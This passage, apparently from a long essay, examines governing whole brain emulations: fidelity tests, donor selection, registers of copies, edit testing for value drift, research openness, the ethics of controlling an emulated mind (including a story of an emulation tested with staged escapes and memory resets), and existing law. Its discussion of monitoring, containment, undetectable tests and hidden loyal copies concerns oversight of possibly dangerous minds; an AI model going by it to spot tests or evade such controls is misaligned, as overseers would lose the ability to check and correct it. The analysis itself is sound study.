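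The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, a 2026 response to the publicity about Eon's virtual fly, argues that performance is the wrong standard. If a virtual body already knows how to walk, even random signals from the brain model can make it appear to walk with purpose. The foundation wants researchers to check whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns and rhythms as a living animal's, including when the animal isn't performing a task. For an upload, they would also have to check whether the model has the memories of a particular individual.

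Researchers would then have to agree on what "the same patterns" means. According to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, a recent review found well over 30 methods in use for comparing neural activity. A company could try them all and publish the most flattering result. Suppose a poor model has a 5 per cent chance of passing any one comparison by luck. If the comparisons were independent, its chance of passing at least one of 30 would be:

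1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

Many of the methods overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but the temptation would remain. One remedy is to require laboratories to name the method and the pass mark before they run the test. This is an inference from the problem, though *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* proposes common benchmarks and a reporting checklist. It puts both in a group of projects that start at around $100,000, which is very little compared with the price of a scan.

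Another published idea is to practise on brains whose contents are already known. In the Carboncopies Foundation's *The Brain Emulation Challenge*, researchers try to reconstruct artificial circuits from simulated data, and the organisers can score them exactly because they built the circuits. Other Carboncopies documentation proposes comparing the mix of neuron types, the correlation between firing patterns and the complexity of the activity. But an artificial circuit contains only what its designers thought to include. If real memories depend on something else, a method could score perfectly on these tests and still fail on Ruth's brain.

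The same problem arises when engineers compress a finished emulation. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) distinguishes two tests for simplified models of brain activity. One checks whether the simplified model matches the detailed simulation it came from, and the other checks whether the whole system reproduces measurements from real brains. A model can pass either test and fail the other. So a company could truthfully announce that its 100-chip emulation of Ruth behaves exactly like its 20,000-chip one, even if neither accurately reproduced Ruth herself.

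Animal tests would show that the method can copy learning and memory, but not that a copied person will keep promises or stay honest after gaining power, because those traits can't be tested in mice. The tests would also do animals considerable harm. According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, Sandberg pointed out in a talk that scientists will probably have to experiment on living animals before they can make virtual ones accurate enough to replace them.

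### Choosing the first person

*Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes a selection process modelled partly on NASA's choice of the first astronauts. The project would advertise worldwide for volunteers aged 21 to 65 and exclude people with serious brain injuries, certain psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violence. The rest would take personality tests made deliberately long and tedious to discourage anyone half-hearted. The finalists would then live with the research team for as long as the budget allowed, so that the team could get to know them and they had time to change their minds.

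The project would bar its own staff and their relatives from being uploaded, because they might feel pressure to volunteer and their colleagues couldn't judge them objectively. The Human Genome Project had a similar rule for laboratory staff who wanted to donate DNA. Feygin and colleagues want volunteers who care more about others' welfare than about power and know enough about AI to understand the danger. Ideally, the project would upload several AI safety researchers at once, in case one of them behaved badly.

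Screening like this could exclude some obviously dangerous candidates, but it would be worse at identifying good ones. Finalists will behave well at breakfast if they know the people eating with them are choosing among them. Tedious tests select for determination, which reckless people can have as easily as cautious ones. Feygin and colleagues also want someone who avoids conflict, but Ruth is worth copying largely because she tells clients no.

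The donor's consent would have to cover more than any medical consent form does. The staff might learn her secrets and those of people close to her, so Feygin and colleagues suggest seeking consent from close relatives too. They also ask whether a donor who regretted the decision could withdraw, since ethical rules might forbid switching off the running emulation. Their question assumes the donor is still alive, but after a destructive scan only the emulation could regret the decision.

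A project could avoid relying on one person by combining data from many brains, as Schons expects the first project to do. It would then have no single biography to check. Thousands of donors might each agree to contribute, but none could consent on behalf of the new mind.

### Recording, housing and counting the copies

Once Ruth's emulation exists, its owner has a commercial reason to call it Ruth, whatever it contains. A record could show whether each value in the emulation was measured from her brain, estimated from other brains, adjusted to make the model work better, or edited later. Labelling the source takes only two bits per synapse, or about 42 terabytes for 170 trillion synapses, which is a little over 1 per cent of the emulation's size.

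The record would make it harder to pass off a heavily adjusted model as a faithful copy. It follows from the Carboncopies Foundation's demand that anyone who claims to have made an upload publish open-source code and data that others can audit. But the record wouldn't measure character, because one edited circuit can change what Ruth approves while leaving nearly everything else in her unchanged.

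Owners could also keep an honest record for one copy and run another. Inspectors could guard against this with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole file that changes if any value in the file changes. However, a learning emulation constantly alters itself, so a fingerprint would prove only how it started. To check a later state, inspectors would have to rerun the original file with everything the copy had seen and heard, and see whether they got the same result. This would require the chips to repeat their arithmetic exactly. Replaying one working year would cost as much as the year itself, about $80 million, so in practice inspectors would check a few hours chosen at random.

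The computers would need protection against thieves and anyone who wanted to alter Ruth secretly. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015) reports his view that engineers could build systems that keep data encrypted at every stage. Nobody did so at the time, because such systems were inconvenient, and cloud servers decrypted data to work on it. Chip makers have since begun to sell processors, such as the H100, that shield data while it is in use. An emulation would need that protection to work across thousands of chips exchanging messages every tenth of a millisecond.

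Strong encryption would also shut out inspectors unless they held a key. One compromise we can infer is to split the key, so that the owner and an outside body must both agree before anyone starts, copies or edits Ruth. This would stop a single corrupt employee, but it wouldn't stop the two organisations from colluding, and it would give Ruth no say.

A register could list every copy, its owner, its purpose, the chips it runs on and the saved state it came from. It would be meant to prevent anyone from keeping a hidden workforce, or a hidden group of copies loyal to one ruler. If each copy needed 20,000 chips, hiding one would be difficult. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would draw up to 14 megawatts, and inspectors could look for buildings with that kind of power supply. A copy compressed onto 100 chips would draw up to 70 kilowatts and could run in an office basement.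 Enforcing the register would then depend on tracing who had bought chips, including old ones. The register would also have to cover stored copies, which use no chips until somebody starts them.

### Editing Ruth and putting her to work

The inferred rule is to allow only small, reversible edits and to test each one against unedited copies, so that inspectors catch value drift before it builds up. Giving ten edited and ten unedited copies a year of experience would cost about $1.4 billion, even at five times normal speed, so owners would push for shorter tests.

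An emulation could pass many short tests and still fail often in use. Suppose an edited Ruth goes through 1,000 one-hour tests and never approves an unsafe design. By a standard statistical rule, inspectors can then be 95 per cent confident that she fails fewer than about 3 such tests in 1,000. If 50 copies each made ten decisions a day, a failure rate just below that limit would still mean one or two unsafe approvals every day. To lower the limit to one in a million, inspectors would need about three million tests without a failure, which would cost $24 billion at $8,000 for each hour of thinking. Even then, the limit would apply to her real work only if the tests resembled it and Ruth couldn't tell the difference.

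Inspectors would also have to compare each edited version of Ruth with unedited copies of the first Ruth that have aged as much, rather than with the previous version. Suppose an edit may change Ruth's refusal rate by no more than one percentage point. If each version only has to resemble the one before it, 20 edits could lower the rate by 20 points without breaking the rule.

Finally, reviewers outside the company need the power to stop the work, because an owner who has spent billions of dollars has a strong incentive to explain away a bad result. The reviewers could read the record, order their own tests, speak to Ruth in private and suspend all her copies at once. This goes well beyond the peer review that the Carboncopies Foundation asks for, since a journal that rejects a paper has no power to shut down a data centre.

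Good reviewers would be scarce. In such a small field, most people who understood Ruth's model would be its makers, their friends or their rivals. Reviewers would also have to act quickly. At five times normal speed, a copy that did something alarming on Friday evening would have more than twelve days of experience before the office opened on Monday. A government that was racing another country might also overrule the reviewers.

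### Who should see the research

Reviewers and the outside scientists who check their work need information, but the more widely it spreads, the more people can misuse it. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that open technology seems safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but may be more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. Citing some arguments that security is achievable, they tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free, open-source software.

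Suppose the program that runs Ruth has a flaw. If thousands of outside engineers can read the program, one of them may find the flaw and report it, and her owner can repair it. But if nobody can ever make such systems secure, there will always be another flaw, and publishing the program helps thieves look for it. It would also give them the software to run the emulations they steal.

Their condition concerns the computers and doesn't settle whether AI developers would benefit from the research. If they would, as *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues, open research could be harmful even if no one stole an emulation. But the post also describes a drawback of secrecy. In AI safety research, its example, a small group that keeps everything to itself probably won't understand enough to solve the problem, while groups that worked in public have helped make AI more powerful.

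The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of information. Outsiders could learn a lot from a laboratory's test methods, pass marks and failures without learning how to build anything. A newly discovered learning rule would be useful to Flourish and every other company that wants to borrow ideas from the brain. Publishing the scan of a person would let anyone with enough chips run her. It would make sense to publish all the test results, let vetted reviewers study the learning rules on secure machines, and never release the scan. The drawback is that outsiders couldn't fully repeat the work, and repeating the work is how scientists usually find out that someone is wrong.

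### How the safeguards could wrong the emulation

If Ruth's emulation is conscious, it is someone who could suffer from the controls described so far. Bradley and Saad (2025) make this case in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* with a story about an emulation called Emma.

In the story, AI causes disasters in the 2030s and governments ban more advanced models. By 2080, a company called OpenMind has turned to emulation, which the ban permits, and built Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first she can hardly think, and she spends millions of years of her own time in states like dreaming or psychosis while engineers adjust her. When she becomes coherent, OpenMind tests whether she would harm humanity. It lets her believe that she has escaped, gives her apparent chances to copy herself or kill her enemies, and erases her memory and alters her mind whenever she chooses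 badly. It also stages bereavements and betrayals to test whether she stays loyal, and then sells copies of her.

Bradley and Saad list ten ways OpenMind may have wronged her. Several come directly from measures a careful overseer would want.

| Measure | Purpose | Possible wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staged temptations and losses | To see how she behaves when she thinks nobody is watching | Deception and suffering |
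| Constant monitoring | To notice dangerous plans early | Surveillance without real consent |
| A sealed computer | To prevent escape and theft | Imprisonment of someone innocent |
| Resets and edits to her beliefs | To remove hostile goals | Brainwashing |
| Limits on her abilities | To keep her from becoming dangerous | Stunted development |
| Deletion of failed versions | To get rid of unsafe copies | Destruction of a person |

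OpenMind may also have wronged Emma by creating her for its own purposes, exploiting her labour and giving her no political voice. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds, though they don't claim that an ethical process is impossible. In their view, developers should wait until they have answers to these problems.

Bradley and Saad reject the defence that Emma's life is good overall, perhaps because the company gives her a lot of pleasure to make up for the harm. They argue that owners would probably not pay for this, just as most people buy cheaper meat from animals that lived badly. A kindness also doesn't cancel a wrong, so someone who punches a colleague can't justify it by having supported her pay rise. And pleasure for a later copy doesn't benefit the earlier ones that the company deleted.

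OpenMind might also say that if it slowed down, a less scrupulous rival would win. Bradley and Saad point out that every company can use this excuse, which helps create the race it describes. They admit that the ethics of such races are difficult. The excuse is stronger when the danger is an unsafe emulation with many copies, since biological people have interests too, and some testing is better than none.

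Doubting that Emma is conscious doesn't help much either. Bradley and Saad think it is reasonable to put the chance that she is conscious and has moral interests at 50 per cent or more. They think it is unreasonable to put the chance that her interests are comparable to a person's below 1 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, they argue, the risk needs justifying, because there are so many copies and they live for so long.

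In the story, one stage of Emma's testing fits about ten million years of her experience into just under two years of real time. That is equivalent to five million emulations running at normal speed, a thousand times more than all the chips forecast for the end of 2027 could support. Better hardware may exist by 2080, but the argument doesn't depend on the large numbers, because a single emulation living through one staged bereavement would raise the same moral question.

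### How Ruth's case differs from Emma's

Emma begins as a jumble of other people's brains, and engineers have to train her into a functioning mind. Bradley and Saad argue that she can't consent to this training, because it happens before she can consent to anything. A faithful copy of Ruth would wake as a competent adult who remembers signing the form. She might need far less reshaping, and she would at least know what she had agreed to.

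Ruth's earlier consent still wouldn't settle everything, because people can usually withdraw from an experiment, and she may feel differently about confinement after a year of it. Consent also has to be informed, which conflicts with tests that work only if she doesn't recognise them. She could agree before the scan that testers may deceive her without warning, as a bank clerk might accept surprise inspections. That would make the deception more honest, but it might also make her a worse supervisor. If someone tells her that a bridge is about to collapse, she may suspect a test and lose time checking.

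Controls that make an emulation safe could also make it a perfect servant. Salamon compares a possible institution of emulations to a panopticon, a prison in which a guard can watch any inmate without being seen. The repeated tests and carefully defined roles she suggests for trusted emulations could make a whole organisation more predictable than any of its members. She calls the picture rather dystopian and accepts that moral objections might prevent anyone from building such an institution. The arrangement also worries people for political reasons, because a government could use it to run a safe laboratory or a loyal secret police, and the emulations inside might be unable to tell which they were serving.

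*Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) argues that worries about the vulnerability of conscious emulations are more a matter of institutional design than of individual ethics. Ruth depends on her owner for her memory, her surroundings and her continued existence. A considerate owner could sell her to a cruel one, so she needs protections that would still apply after the sale.

### Possible compromises

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for deciding how to treat virtual animals. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer, so researchers should assume that an emulated animal may feel what the real one would. They could give it virtual painkillers or leave out the systems that produce pain. He also says people should assume that emulated humans have feelings and rights, even if they doubt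 it.

Virtual painkillers can interfere with fidelity tests. Animals learn from pain, so an emulated mouse that can't feel any may learn differently from a real mouse, and the test may then fail to reveal an error in the learning rules. The same problem would arise with Ruth, whose caution comes from a painful memory. Researchers could use painkillers in most experiments and use unaltered copies only in the few tests that outside reviewers decide need them.

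Sandberg also warns that early scans might be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations, which their makers would have a duty to look after. Running one emulation around the clock at $40,000 an hour comes to about $350 million a year, so a project that produced ten damaged people before it succeeded would owe $3.5 billion a year in care. A laboratory that couldn't set aside that much money shouldn't start. Sandberg leaves open whether a laboratory could instead store the damaged emulations and try to make better ones.

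At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing a 3.5-petabyte emulation would cost $70,000 a month, less than running it for two hours. Reviewers could therefore require that an emergency stop pause a copy and never delete it. A paused copy feels nothing, and someone could restart it when there was a safer place for it to live. Sandberg points out that emulations can have partial deaths, in which a person restored from a backup loses only the memories made since. That seems less bad than dying, though the lost memories might include those of a friendship.

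Bradley and Saad doubt that backups solve the problem. Each backup may be another person created for convenience, and there has to be a plan to stop its owner from eventually destroying it. They also doubt that paying emulations or appointing an officer to defend their welfare would be enough. Both would help, but a wage means little to someone who can't look for another job, and an officer employed by the company has no influence in a country that later buys a copy.

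A fairer arrangement for Ruth would combine several of these measures. Before the scan, she would agree to a limited number of copies, particular kinds of test and a fixed period of work. Afterwards, any copy could speak privately to an advocate whom the company didn't pay, and could ask to stop and go into storage. A copy couldn't demand release onto the internet, because the danger to other people would be too great. The arrangement would therefore still wrong her, because she would be a prisoner who had committed no crime. The best way to limit that wrong is to make very few copies, or to delay making them.

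### What existing law would cover

No court has ruled on the legal status of an emulated person, so any answer has to come from laws written for other purposes.

The European Union's AI Act applies to machine-based systems that have some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs, such as decisions, that can affect their surroundings. These systems don't have to adapt after release, though they may, so even a frozen emulation could qualify. It is unclear whether an emulation would "infer" in the Act's sense, because the preamble explains the term by referring to machine learning and to reasoning from encoded knowledge, and a copy made purely by measuring a brain doesn't fit either description neatly. The more gaps in the copy engineers fill with machine learning, the more clearly it would count as an AI system under the Act, and the weaker the case would be that it is Ruth.

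If the Act applies, most duties depend on what the emulation does. One that screened job applicants would count as high-risk, and its provider would have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The Act requires the overseers to be "natural persons". An emulated supervisor probably wouldn't qualify, which complicates the plan to have trusted emulations oversee AI.

The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that could pose a systemic risk, and it presumes such a risk when training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. An emulation has no training run in the usual sense, but it learns as it runs. At 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, it would pass that threshold after about 193 days, but the Act doesn't specify whether ordinary experience counts as training.

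Many of the most dangerous steps could fall outside the Act. It exempts systems that developers build and use only for scientific research, most testing before a product goes on sale, and military systems. Ruth's scan, her first year and her first edits might all take place in a laboratory with no obligations to the AI regulators. The Act also does not protect AI systems for their own sake.

Current audit laws are narrower still. New York City requires employers to get an independent audit comparing how often their automated hiring tools favour people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. An emulation might come under either law if it scored job applicants or moderated posts, but the auditors wouldn't have to check whether it was a faithful copy or whether its values had changed.

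Colorado and California both added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, but those laws might not cover the most complete record anyone could make of a mind. Both define neural data as information from measuring the *activity* of a person's nervous system. Recordings made while Ruth was alive would fit that definition, but a wiring map made from slices of her preserved brain shows structure, so it might not.

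A destructive scan creates a further gap in Europe, because the EU's general data protection law doesn't cover the dead, though member states may make their own rules. If Ruth dies in the scan, her rights over the data could end as soon as the data exists. If some future method left her alive, she might be able to demand the erasure of her data, which the law allows in some circumstances, even though that data might be another person who wanted to live. Her relatives might also have rights over what the emulation remembers about them, but nobody could find those memories in the file to remove them.

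Almost no law covers the copying of people. Sandberg asks in the Live Science interview whether a contract binds both copies when one party is duplicated, whether all copies of a married person are married, and whether they share the guilt for an earlier crime. He also asks how to divide property and votes, and whether an inactive backup gets a share. Feygin and colleagues also ask whether an emulation must honour an agreement that only the original signed. Legislators could leave some of these questions until they arise, but they need to settle ownership before the first scan. If the company that ran Ruth went bankrupt, its creditors might try to sell her file along with the chips, and she would have no clear right to object.
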